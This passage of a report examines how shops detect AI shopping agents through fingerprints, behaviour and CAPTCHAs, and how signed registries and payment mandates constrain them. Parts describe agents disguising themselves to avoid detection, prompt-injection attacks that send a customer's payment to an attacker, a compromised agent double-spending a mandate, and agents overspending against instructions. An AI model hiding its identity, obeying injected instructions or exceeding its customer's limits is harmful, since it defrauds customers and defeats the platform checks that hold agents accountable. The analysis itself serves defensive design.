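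A shop that refuses declared agents can give their makers a reason to hide them. Suppose the shop detects and blocks 20% of a hidden agent's orders, so the other 80% go through. If it accepts at least 80% of orders from declared agents, their makers gain nothing by hiding them. If it refuses all declared agents, makers gain by hiding them if each detection costs the maker less than four completed orders are worth (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4).

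An agent may lose almost nothing by hiding its identity from Amazon. If it is caught, Amazon usually blocks it, but Amazon also blocks declared agents it doesn't want. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added ChatGPT-User to the visitors it disallows in its robots.txt file. ChatGPT uses that name when it fetches pages to answer someone's question, so giving its name made it easy to exclude. Perplexity declined to send a label that would have let Amazon block the Assistant. A blanket refusal therefore weakens the second premise, that a platform can recognise an agent and learn whose it is, because it discourages agents from identifying themselves, which is the easiest way for a platform to recognise them.

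Shops can give honest makers a reason to label their agents without admitting every agent. They could let labelled agents search and fill a basket but ask the customer to confirm the payment, in line with Shopify's notice, and reserve outright blocks for agents that hide or have a record of bad orders. A maker caught hiding its agent would then lose access it would otherwise have had. This would not stop fraudsters from hiding their agents.

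Hiding also doesn't always keep an agent from being blocked. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing, yet Amazon detected and blocked it.

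## Telling an AI agent from a person

Amazon could block Muse only because it recognised the agent. Any shop that wants to bar undeclared agents, or serve them on special terms, has to work out from technical traces whether a person or a program is clicking. Bot detection combines many clues, most of which are weak evidence on their own.

Two research teams measured these clues in 2026 by sending agents to websites built for the purpose. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, with 1,000 trials per agent. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents between January and May on sites with different defences. Both teams then trained software to recognise each agent and to separate agents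 from people.

### What a website can measure

A shop knows a visitor's internet address before it sends the first page. It can look up whether the address belongs to a home broadband provider or a data centre, and whether anyone has reported abuse from it. In the Lille experiments, a reputation service classed 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to data centres. But an agent in the customer's own browser uses the customer's internet address, and some remote agents also reach sites through household connections. In the same study, only 1% of the addresses used by Skyvern, a remote agent, appeared to belong to data centres.

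The connection is another clue. To set up an encrypted connection, a browser first sends a list of the encryption methods and features it supports. Different programs send different lists, so a site can turn the list into a short code, called the connection fingerprint, and compare it with the codes of known programs. ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool in the Lille study produced. But Claude for Chrome, an agent that runs as an extension in the customer's browser, had the same codes as Chrome used by a person.

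Once the page has loaded, a script can read the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and many other details, which together form the browser fingerprint. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 cores in both studies, an unusual number for a home computer. When an agent runs in the customer's browser, though, the fingerprint mostly describes the customer's machine. When Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent Browser Use on the same Mac, all three had the same fingerprint.

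The way a person uses a mouse and keyboard is harder for an agent to copy. A person's mouse leaves a continuous, slightly curved trail. FP-Agent tested seven agents, and all of their pointers jumped straight to the spot they clicked. The agents also scrolled in jumps. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole phrases into text boxes, while three others typed with average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keys. The students typed much more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. ChatGPT Agent also used the Windows shortcut for pasting while its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

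The two studies use different measures. The Lille figures are the share of visits that the software correctly attributed to a particular tool or to a person. FP-Agent reports an F1 score, which combines the share of the software's labels that were right with the share of each class's members that it found. A perfect score is 1.

| Clues available to the software | Fayolle and colleagues: correct | Wang and colleagues: F1 score |
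|---|---|---|
| Network address | 59.6% | |
| Connection fingerprint | 45.4% | |
| Address and connection | 80.6% | |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | | 0.9994 |
| Everything the study used | 99.3% | 1.00 |

### How the clues become a score

FP-Agent's software used 418 measurements of the browser and 50 of behaviour. It built a series of small decision trees from hundreds of examples of each agent. Each tree checks a few of the measurements and adjusts the score for every type of visitor. Companies that sell such tools keep their formulas secret, but a simplified calculation shows how the evidence adds up.

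Suppose 1% of a shop's visitors are agents, so the odds that any one visitor is an agent are 1 to 99. If data-centre addresses are 20 times as common among agents as among people, a visit from such an address raises the odds to 20 to 99. An odd connection fingerprint that is 5 times as common among agents, and an odd screen size that is 10 times as common, raise them to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. (Multiplying like this assumes that the clues are independent. Trained software can learn how they overlap.)

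When an agent runs in a customer's own browser, the address, connection and screen are the customer's, so the odds that the visitor is an agent stay at 1 to 99. Only behaviour can raise them. If a jumping pointer is 200 times as common among agents as among people, seeing one raises the probability that the visitor is an agent to about 67%, which may be enough to justify a further check but not a block.

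The shop chooses the thresholds. It might admit visitors who score below 50%, challenge those between 50% and 95%, and block the rest. Lower thresholds catch more agents and inconvenience more people.

### CAPTCHAs and other challenges

When a score is uncertain, the site can give the visitor a test, such as a CAPTCHA. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, writes that these tests were meant to be easy for people and hard for software, but that software now passes them faster than people do. Newer versions, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, often show no puzzle and instead score the browser and its behaviour in the background.

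Agents are better at solving puzzles than at entering the answers as a person would. In *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a 90% success rate across ten kinds of puzzle on uncluttered pages. For eight of the ten, the researchers also checked whether the clicks and drags fitted a genuine attempt. With this check, Opus's success rate on those eight fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. Stronger models have since replaced both.

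Puzzles designed to block AI agents can still work. People passed the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) 98.8% of the time, while agents mostly failed, often because they looked at the right part of the page but chose the wrong action, such as pressing "Submit" when they should have dragged something. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) relays a case from an Anthropic report in which one of the company's most powerful models took so long to decide which shape didn't match the others that the challenge expired. That is only one anecdote, and agents may soon be able to solve the puzzles that stop them now.

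Other sites make the visitor's computer do a calculation before letting it in. This barely delays a single customer, but the computing costs add up for someone copying millions of pages. The calculation doesn't deter a shopping agent, which visits few pages and runs a full browser. All six agents in the Lille study passed this kind of test.

The Lille team tested the agents against nine combinations of defences, ranging from a request to stay away to several layers at once. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, got past all nine, as did Claude for Chrome running on the Sonnet 4.5 model. ChatGPT Agent solved a CAPTCHA that stopped most of the other agents, but it could not get past Turnstile.

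Agents that tried to hide their automation were often easier to detect. Two of the agents offer settings meant to conceal automation, and both failed reCAPTCHA v3 only when those settings were on. Fayolle and colleagues found that such settings can change some details of a browser and leave others alone, which produces combinations that real browsers rarely have. However, one agent in hidden mode got past a Cloudflare blocker that had stopped its ordinary version.

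### Why deployed tools miss agents that researchers can recognise

Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free protection against AI bots and sent the seven agents back to their site. The protection fully blocked only Manus, Meta's remote agent. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably did not have to work out that it was a bot. The protection also recognised some requests from the servers of three other agents' makers, but those agents still finished their tasks.

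According to Fortune (2026), commercial bot-detection systems can count only traffic that is labeled as automated or matches a known signature. The Lille team found that one of Cloudflare's free tools let in simple scraping programs whose requests openly included their names, apparently because they came from a university network with a good reputation.

The researchers' task was also easier than a shop's. They had hundreds of labelled recordings of each agent and knew that every visitor was either a student or one of seven programs. FP-Agent needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results using all its clues, and about three minutes using behaviour alone, while many commercial tools have to decide when the first page loads. A shop also loses a sale whenever it mistakenly turns away a customer, so it has reason to set its thresholds leniently.

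Amazon's experience fits this pattern. It struggled to block Perplexity's Assistant, which runs on the customer's computer. It did recognise Muse, which appears to run on Meta's computers and so leaves more of the clues that existing tools detect.

### How far the results carry over to shops

FP-Agent's perfect score is based on few people. The 56 students produced 546 recordings, and the researchers set aside a fifth of all recordings for testing, which would include about 109 from students. Even with no mistakes on those 109, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% (roughly 3 ÷ 109, at 95% confidence). The uncertainty is greater because each student contributed several recordings. Undergraduates are also unlikely to type and scroll like shoppers in general. The Lille study's human visits came from just two Linux computers, so its software may have learned features specific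 to those machines.

A low false-alarm rate matters because agents are still rare. They made up a tiny percentage of the traffic that HUMAN Security recorded in 2025, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). Suppose one visit in 1,000 comes from an agent, and a tool catches every agent but also flags 1% of human visits. In a million visits, it would flag 1,000 from agents and 9,990 from people, so about ten of every eleven alarms would be false.

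Some vendors say they do far better. DataDome puts its rate of false positives below 0.01%, according to the comparison site AIMultiple, which would mean at most 100 people wrongly flagged in a million visits. That rate doesn't measure how many agents get through. *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a test by Resemble AI, which sells a detector. The company found that six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents and that its own caught at least 98.8%, but it gave neither the sample size nor the share of people flagged. Without that share, the catch rate doesn't show how well the tool tells agents from people, because a tool that flagged everyone would catch every agent.

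Detection can also get worse on tasks the software wasn't trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained their software on flights and forums and tested it on shopping, the F1 score from behaviour alone fell from almost 1 to 0.74. Adding the browser fingerprint raised it to 0.97. However, the local agents in the study ran on only a handful of machines, so the software could learn to recognise those machines. It couldn't do that for agents on millions of customers' computers. For an agent in a customer's own browser, a shop should probably expect a score closer to 0.74 until it has recordings from its own pages.

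### Identifying the model behind the clicks

If a shop knows that a visitor is an agent, it may also be able to tell which language model controls it. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models questions to research on Wikipedia and products to find, but not buy, on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and the pauses between them. The pauses were the most useful clue, because models differ in how long they take to choose their next action.

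The software's average F1 scores on the two shopping tasks were 0.74 and 0.73, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. Its average across all four tasks rose from 0.27 after ten recorded events to 0.72 after a hundred.

These results depended heavily on the program that connects the model to the browser. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one program and tested on another, six models became almost impossible to tell apart. Training on both restored scores to between 0.74 and 0.81. A shop would therefore need recordings of each popular combination of model and program. Recognising a model missing from the training data was harder still. Results were mostly better than chance, but often only slightly.

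Knowing which model an agent runs on is of limited use for enforcement. Thousands of agents from different companies may run on one model, so its name doesn't identify the company that made the agent, let alone the customer using it. The name could help a marketplace notice that complaints cluster around one model, but it could also help fraudsters. ScamWorld found that sham shops deceived some models about three times as often as others. A fraudster who could recognise the vulnerable models could show the scam only to them and an honest page to everyone else.

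### Agents that learn to move like people

The agents in FP-Agent weren't designed to look human. Their makers wanted them to complete tasks, and a pointer that jumps to the right button is enough for that. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents get better at imitating people and today's clues become less reliable. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within the four months of their experiments.

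Detectors can adapt as well. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that random delays between actions made software trained on undelayed recordings less accurate, but that retraining it on delayed ones restored most of its accuracy. Collecting recordings for all 14 models took about three days and $2,890 in fees, and the retraining took about three seconds. A large marketplace could easily repeat this whenever a popular agent changes. It couldn't do so for a private agent it has never seen, and fraudsters are the people most likely to build one.

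How fast agents become more human-like depends partly on the shops. Shops that refuse all agents give makers a reason to disguise them, whereas in shops that admit agents, typing at human speed only slows an agent down. In the long run, behaviour is therefore a good way to recognise popular agents whose makers don't mind, but it is unreliable for catching determined impostors. A cryptographic signature would identify the agents of honest makers with less guesswork.

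### Automated is not the same as dishonest

Even a detector that never mistook a person for an AI agent, or an agent for a person, could not tell a shop which agents were disobeying their customers. It would flag both the undeclared shopper, which buys the right headphones for $120 as its customer asked, and the overspender, which pays $150. Both paste their text and jump to the "Buy" button, and the shop has never seen the instruction that the overspender breaks. If one agent in a hundred overspends, blocking them all would refuse 99 good orders to stop one bad one.

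Better detection wouldn't help much with the other test cases either. A sham shop has no reason to turn away an agent that is about to pay it. A dishonest seller's software often works through channels the marketplace built for automation, so the marketplace gains little from learning that the software is automated. The way the ownerless agent types can't show who, if anyone, will pay its debts.

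For years, bot detection worked without separating harmful bots from legitimate ones, because the bots that worried shops were mostly harmful. In *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, Worley (2026) argues that defences built to admit humans and block or challenge machines no longer suit the web, because legitimate shoppers' agents now trigger them. Worley is an executive at SEON, which sells fraud detection, but the point still holds. Much of the harm from older bots came from volume, as when a script tried 10,000 stolen passwords or bought every ticket to a concert. A shop can limit the number of attempts or purchases without knowing whether a person is making them.

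A high bot score is more useful as a reason to check with the customer. The shop could send the item and price to the customer's phone and wait for approval. That would reveal the overspender's extra $30 and delay the undeclared shopper's customer by only a few seconds. A confirmation button on the page would not work, because the agent could press it. Used this way, bot detection supports part of the second premise, that a platform can recognise an agent and learn whose it is. It gives almost no support to the third, that a platform can tell misbehaviour from ordinary trade.

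### Customers whose software looks like a bot

Many disabled people use software that produces the same traces as an agent. Someone who can't hold a mouse may move around a page with the keyboard, a switch or voice commands, and so leave no pointer trail. Dictation can enter a whole phrase at once, as ChatGPT Agent's pasting does. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, let users jump from heading to heading without smooth scrolling. Neither FP-Agent nor the Lille study was designed to measure how often its software would mistake these customers for agents.

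An average error rate can hide such mistakes. Suppose 1% of customers use assistive software, and a detector challenges or turns away half of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. Its overall false alarm rate would be about 0.6%, low enough to seem tolerable. A shop would notice the problem only if it tested the detector with people who use assistive software.

CAPTCHAs can shut out disabled customers. A blind customer can't solve a picture puzzle, and one who is also deaf can't solve an audio puzzle either. CAPTCHAs that score behaviour instead of setting a puzzle may penalise people who use a page in unusual ways, and Fayolle and colleagues cite earlier research that raised accessibility concerns about this type. The Lille team found that combining different kinds of defence stopped most of the automated tools, but warned that adding many CAPTCHAs could make a site much harder for legitimate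 visitors to use.

For some of these customers, the agent is the assistive software. A person who finds a crowded shopping page unusable may be able to tell an agent what to buy, and a shop that blocks the agent loses that customer too. A shop that needs reassurance could accept a login from a known device, a code sent by text message, or a phone call, so that customers don't have to solve a visual puzzle or move a mouse in a way that looks human.

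## Registered agents and signed records of what the customer allowed

Bot detection can at best show that a visitor is software. A shop or bank dealing with a shopping agent also needs to know which software it is, which customer it acts for and what that customer allowed it to buy. Checking each of these takes a separate technique, and an agent can pass one check and fail another.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to find running shoes, women's size 9, for under $120.

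| Question | Technique | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | A signature on each request, checked against a register of agents | Whether the agent shops well |
| Whom does it act for? | A customer identifier or card credential sent with the request | Whether that customer wanted these shoes |
| What did the customer allow? | A mandate, meaning a signed record of the customer's limits | Whether the limits match what the customer meant |

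### A signed request, step by step

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 as a way for agents to prove who they are. The agent's maker keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the maker's signature, and anyone can use the public key to check it.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, explain the procedure, which for the shoes would go like this:

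1. The agent's maker registers with Visa or Mastercard, which lists the maker's public key in a directory.
2. The agent asks the shop for the page with the shoes. Its software signs the shop's web address and the location of the page, along with the time, an expiry time, the identifier of its key and a random value that it will use only once. It also adds a tag that says whether it is browsing or paying.
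3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key from the directory.
4. The checker confirms that the signature has not expired, that the one-time value has not appeared before and that the tag is valid.
5. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, using the request it received, and tests the signature against that text.
6. If any check fails, the checker can reject the request. If they all pass, the shop's own rules decide what the agent may do.

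In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature is valid for an hour. Without the one-time value, a thief who copied the request could send it again within that hour and pass for the agent. The checker has to remember each used value only until its signature expires. The sample signature covers the shop's address and the page but not the contents of a basket, so it identifies the visitor but doesn't confirm the order.

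Signing requests suits agents that run on a company's computers. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, end users direct a signed agent, and the remote browser service or other infrastructure it runs on signs its requests. The shop may therefore learn which company hosts the agent but not who built it. Agents in a customer's own browser are harder to include. If a maker put its private key inside a browser extension, anyone who installed the extension could extract the key and sign as that agent. To prevent this, the maker would have to sign each request from its own servers or give every copy a separate key.

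### Linking the agent to a customer and a card

According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an agent using Visa's protocol can send a shop more than its identity, including data showing whether its customer already has an account there and payment details for the checkout. The shoe shop could then treat the order as coming from a returning customer, even though it arrives from an unfamiliar data centre.

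In Visa's system for developers, the agent pays with a token, a substitute number that Visa links to the customer's card, so it does not need the real card number. The customer sets up a passkey, a login credential tied to one device, and approves a purchase instruction. Visa checks the agent's signature when the agent requests the payment credentials, so registration matters even if the shop never checks one.

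Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses tokens. According to Legal Context Protocol, an outside project, Agent Pay adds a changing security code that fits into the card fields of an ordinary checkout form. A shop can accept these payments without rewriting its checkout. This could help with the many agent orders that come through stores' ordinary pages, where the shop may have no software for checking agents.

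### What the customer signs and what the shop signs

A signature or token doesn't show that the customer set a limit of $120. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records such limits in two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, and the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Both start "open", with limits but no specific purchase, and become "closed" once the agent has chosen one.

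AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase in the customer's absence. Applied to the shoes, it has these steps:

1. The agent drafts the limits. It lists product numbers for acceptable shoes in size 9, names the permitted shops and sets a maximum of $119.99.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the draft to the customer, who approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. The signed open mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
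3. The agent finds a pair for $112 plus $6 shipping. The shop signs a checkout that lists the product and the total of $118, which commits it to fill the order on those terms.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. They contain a hash, a short code computed from the checkout's text that would change if anyone altered the text.
5. The company that holds the customer's card details compares the total and the shop's name with the limits. It releases a payment token only if they fit.
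6. The shop checks that the product is on the customer's list and that the hash matches its own checkout. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to that checkout.

A pair at $150 would fail at the fifth step. This improves on bot detection and card checks because the companies that move the money can compare the price with what the customer allowed. AP2 requires ordinary code to do the checking, so they don't have to trust the agent's arithmetic.

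The procedure is simpler if the customer is present, because the customer sees the finished checkout and signs it directly. A shop that doubts whether an order meets the customer's wishes can also ask the customer to confirm it.

AP2 allows two ways to prove that the approval came from the customer. The customer can hold a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, such as a bank, or the agent's maker can sign with its own key after the customer approves. The second is easier to set up, but the shop then has to trust the maker's claim that the customer agreed, even though the mandate is supposed to restrain that maker's agent.

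*Verifiable Intent* (2026), a compatible format that Mastercard developed with Google, divides the record into layers that different parties sign. A bank or wallet company first gives the customer a credential that lasts about a year. The customer's device uses it to sign the purchase limits, which stay valid for 24 hours to 30 days. The agent then signs the order in two parts, one for the card network and one for the shop. Both parts expire after about five minutes, and a shared code shows that they concern the same order.

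### Who admits agents, and who can strike them off

A register works as enforcement only if its operator removes agents for bad conduct and removal puts them at a disadvantage. Cloudflare's register meets the first condition, because Cloudflare removes services that breach its requirements from its allowlist. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, an agent that wants to enter the register must identify itself reliably, for example with a Web Bot Auth signature, and must not abuse its access. It must also keep its request rate reasonable, follow sites' robots.txt files and not evade site owners' preferences.

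According to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of engineering notes, Cloudflare delisted Perplexity in August 2025 over crawlers that hid their identity, based on a controlled experiment and traffic across its customers' sites. Cloudflare's documentation still lists Perplexity-User as an example of an AI assistant bot, which may mean that Cloudflare readmitted it or never updated the list.

Cloudflare's examples of breaches include unpatched vulnerabilities, internet addresses that an attacker has taken over and traffic that doesn't match the service's stated purpose. None of them concerns what an agent buys, so an agent that ordered the wrong shoes for thousands of customers could stay on the register as long as its traffic followed the rules.

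Visa asks for more before it admits an agent. The agent's maker must have a business identifier, complete security and certification programmes, and register the agent in the Visa Agent Registry Service. The maker first works with test data in two separate environments, and needs Visa's approval to move from each stage to the next. These steps make it much harder to keep up a false owner, so registration gives good support to the second premise, that a platform can recognise an agent and learn whose it is. But Visa's guide for developers has no rule for removing an agent whose customers complain. Visa can presumably end a maker's access under its contracts, but a maker can't tell from the guide how many bad orders would lead to that.

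Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences, so a maker that lost its registration could lose easy entry to many shops at once. The maker would also have the power to correct the fault for all its customers, as the fourth premise requires. The networks could build on this by publishing a limit on wrong or disputed orders for each agent, much as Amazon does for sellers. Until they do, registration can be used to punish agents that hide themselves or overload websites, but it mostly only identifies agents that shop badly.

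Even removing a signed agent may punish the wrong party. Cloudflare distinguishes bots with a single operator from "intermediaries", services that many people direct. If one customer uses such a service to commit fraud, removing the whole service would also shut out its other customers. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the individual user, which would let a shop refuse that person instead.

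### Adoption by late 2026

Card companies are now preparing the businesses that would have to check and process these payments. In November, Visa began the second phase of its Agentic Ready programme in Asia-Pacific with more than 50 acquirers, processors and other partners, including Stripe, Adyen and Rakuten Card. FinWave Japan's *Visa、「Agentic Ready」第2段階を開始、AIエージェント決済の受け入れ整備を拡大* (2026) reports that the partners will test how to identify trusted agents and handle their purchases in live systems, and that more partners will join during 2027. The same week, Visa extended the programme to European merchants, processors and acquirers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026).

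On the agents' side, PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production by late October and expected the number to double in the coming months. The number of partners is weak evidence of how many orders carry a signature or mandate. If Muse hides its identity at other shops, as Amazon says it does on Amazon's site, most of the agent orders in Forter's late-November count came from an agent that no shop could verify by signature.

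The standards are also young. Google has donated AP2, now at version 0.2, to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, whose working groups will continue developing it. Mastercard's spring release of Verifiable Intent was a draft, version 0.1. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, said in March that Mastercard would build the standard into Agent Pay within months. In September, McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reported that the three companies were trying to make their systems work together.

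Small details still need work. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the spending limit as a whole number of cents, but its example gives the maximum as 100.50. A company that followed the definition and one that followed the example could disagree about whether the shoes were within the limit.

### A signed agent that misreads its instruction

An agent with a valid registration and a valid mandate can still buy the wrong shoes. Whether anyone stops it depends on what went wrong and when.

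A precise mandate can catch a mistake the agent makes while choosing a product. Under AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the customer's list contains product numbers, and in the worked example the number for a pair of trainers includes the size. A size 8 would have a different number, so the shop would refuse the order. Under Verifiable Intent, software can enforce limits on amount, payee and merchant, but Mastercard treats brand, colour and size as information only. A $118 pair in the wrong size could therefore pass if the customer's limits didn't name the exact product.

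A mistake made before the customer signs is harder to catch, because the agent drafts the mandate. If the agent takes "running shoes" to include walking shoes, it will put the wrong product numbers on the list. AP2 requires the agent to repeat the task back to the customer, who could then notice the mistake. But someone who delegated the search to save time may well approve a list of unfamiliar model names without reading it closely. The mandate would then record the customer's agreement to the agent's mistake, and could count against the customer in a later dispute.

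More precise limits reduce this risk but also make the agent less useful, because a customer who picks out every acceptable pair in advance has already done most of the shopping. Mastercard's draft gives a less exact example that is probably closer to how people will use agents. The customer allows the agent to buy a racket and some balls for less than $300 from one named shop. Within those limits, the agent could choose a poor racket, or a more expensive one because the agent's maker had a deal with the brand, and the purchase would still pass every check.

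Mandates therefore support the third premise, that a platform can tell misbehaviour from ordinary trade, but only for limits that the customer can write as a number, a date, a product or a name. A bank or shop can easily recognise overspending from a mandate, but can't use it to judge whether the agent chose well.

### Valid signatures on a payment to the wrong party

An agent can also follow its mandate and still pay a criminal. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page may contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and aims to keep any loss within the limits that the customer signed.

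Attackers may get around those limits through the payment system itself. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, found 33 flaws across three agent payment systems, 14 of them in AP2 version 0.2. In an attack on one of the other two systems, a false service description led an agent to send a customer's payment to the attacker. The signatures were valid and the records looked normal. Some models detected the deception and refused, but Louck argues that a better model would not help with most of the flaws because they are in the systems around the model.

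The findings on AP2 come mainly from analysis of its published sample code. They don't show that criminals have stolen money through the protocol, and companies that use it may have added their own protection. Most of these weaknesses appear fixable. Louck built a separate checking program that stopped the attacks it could reach in four of the five classes of system flaw, without changes to the payment systems.

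For the shoes, the list of permitted shops is the best protection. If instructions on a page lead the agent to try to pay an unknown account, the payment company can see that the account isn't on the list and refuse. But if the agent has already put a sham shop on the list and the customer has approved it, all the records will match. The sham shop can sign an accurate checkout for shoes it will never send, because its signature proves who made the offer and what the offer said, but not that the shop will ship anything. In this case, marketplaces' checks on sellers matter more than any check on the agent.

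A compromised agent might get around the $120 limit by presenting the same open mandate to two shops at once and spending $118 at each. AP2 forbids the agent's software from doing this, but it permits payment companies to reject the second order without requiring them to. The cap on losses therefore relies partly on software that, under the protocol's assumptions, an attacker may control. Payment companies could prevent the double spending by marking a single-use mandate as used before they release the money.

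### Agents that stay out, and banks that see only part of the record

Registration is voluntary, so a fraudster can leave an agent unregistered and have it type a stolen card number into an ordinary form. Supporters can reply that registration was never meant to catch every fraudster. If honest agents sign their requests, shops can give them easier access and focus their checks on other visitors. That works only if a large share of honest agents register. Until then, an unsigned visit is weak evidence of bad intent, and a shop that treats it as fraud will lose good orders.

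Mandates can work without registration. AP2 leaves identifying agents to other systems, because the limits it sets are supposed to hold even when nobody trusts the agent. A shop could therefore accept an unknown agent with a mandate from a trusted bank and refuse a registered agent that has no mandate.

Another objection is that the issuer, which must approve the payment, may never see what the customer signed. AP2 sends the list of goods to the shop and the spending limits to the company that holds the card details. The network may also receive the payment mandate, but the issuer may get only a signal that an agent was involved. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* says no single participant in Verifiable Intent sees the full record.

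The issuer doesn't need the full record if someone reliable has already compared the order with it. In PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, a Visa executive explains that the company sends a transaction to the issuing bank if everything matches. A $150 order would then fail before it reached the bank. But the issuer then depends on a check it can't repeat, and when it receives an ordinary card payment, it can't tell whether the customer signed a mandate that wasn't passed on. It would help if every agent payment carried the result of the check or a note that no mandate existed.

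### Small developers and traceable purchases

Registers can favour large companies. An earlier version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, from January 2025, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several websites. A student's shopping agent with twenty users would not have met that minimum. Cloudflare's current description of verified bots mentions no minimum, but Agent Community, a site for agent developers, criticises the register as centralised and says that Cloudflare drops agents when their traffic drops off. Rejected applicants also have to contact Cloudflare's support team to learn why. Visa's certification and business checks probably take a small developer longer than Cloudflare's form.

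Visa lets an "agent enabler" hold the necessary identifier and connect smaller makers to its system, so that a small firm doesn't have to build every connection itself. Cloudflare has proposed a common format for registers, and PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that other organisations can run their own, with each website choosing which ones to trust. A university or consumer group could vouch for small agents in this way. But if most shops only switch on the setting for Visa and Mastercard, an independent register will get its agents into few shops, and the card networks will have a commercial advantage as well as a security role.

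Signed records also make shopping easier to trace. Unlike an ordinary card payment, a mandate adds a signed account of what the customer wanted, including limits the customer might not want the seller to see. A shop that knew the customer would pay up to $120 would have little reason to offer the shoes for $100.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent both reduce this exposure through selective disclosure, which lets an agent reveal only the parts of a signed record that each recipient needs. The shop receives the list of goods, and the payment companies receive the amount. The payment record identifies the basket by a hash that includes a random element, so nobody can work out the contents by testing likely orders. In a dispute, the parties can combine the two parts of the record.

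This protects the customer from the shop and the bank better than from the agent's maker, whose software drafts the limits and may keep the whole conversation. Verifiable Intent ties a customer's signatures to a device key for about a year. Shops that pooled their records might use that key to link one person's purchases, even if each shop had hidden the email address. AP2 also allows companies to share mandates under separate agreements, so a customer's privacy will depend partly on contracts the customer never sees.

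## Fraud scoring when the buyer is a machine

Many agent orders probably reach the payment processor without a mandate or signature. The processor then has to judge from the payment itself whether something is wrong, using a fraud score.

### How a processor scores a payment

Stripe's scoring system, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in less than a tenth of a second, according to *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer's account from 2023. For the $120 headphones, these would include the device, the internet address, and whether the cardholder's name fits the email address. Radar also uses the card's history at other merchants. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* puts the chance that Stripe has seen a card before at more than 92%.

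Fraud scoring also uses velocity checks, which count how often a card, device or internet address has appeared in a short time. Merchants can apply these checks as fixed rules, while a trained model combines the counts with its other inputs.

Engineers train the model on past payments labeled fraudulent or legitimate, based largely on chargebacks and merchants' fraud reports. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* points out that these labels arrive late, because a processor may not learn of a dispute until weeks after the payment.

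The resulting score runs from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar by default blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those from 65 to 74, though some merchants can have staff review them. Merchants can also add their own rules.

Stripe decides whether to approve an order, refuse it or require an extra check by estimating the merchant's profit from each option. Suppose the merchant earns $30 on an honest headphone sale and loses $105 on a fraudulent one, and the chance of fraud is 10%. Approving the order is worth $16.50 on average (0.9 × $30 − 0.1 × $105), and refusing it is worth nothing. The extra check could be 3D Secure, in which the bank may ask the cardholder to confirm the payment, for instance in its app. If this stops all the fraud but loses a fifth of honest customers, it is worth $21.60 (0.9 × 0.8 × $30), making it the best option.

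### Catching card testers

Fraud scoring works well against card testing. A thief who buys a list of stolen cards doesn't know which ones still work, so he uses a program to try each with a tiny payment or save it to an account without buying anything. Merchants pay network fees on these attempts, and Stripe warns that a large number of them can bankrupt a small shop within hours.

A single card test may look harmless, but hundreds of cards used from one device within minutes look suspicious. A popular sale also brings a rush of cards, so Stripe estimates which businesses, banks and types of payment are likely targets. Card networks supply no labels for card testing, so Stripe had to make its own. It combined successful tests, analysis of fraud patterns and manual review, according to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*.

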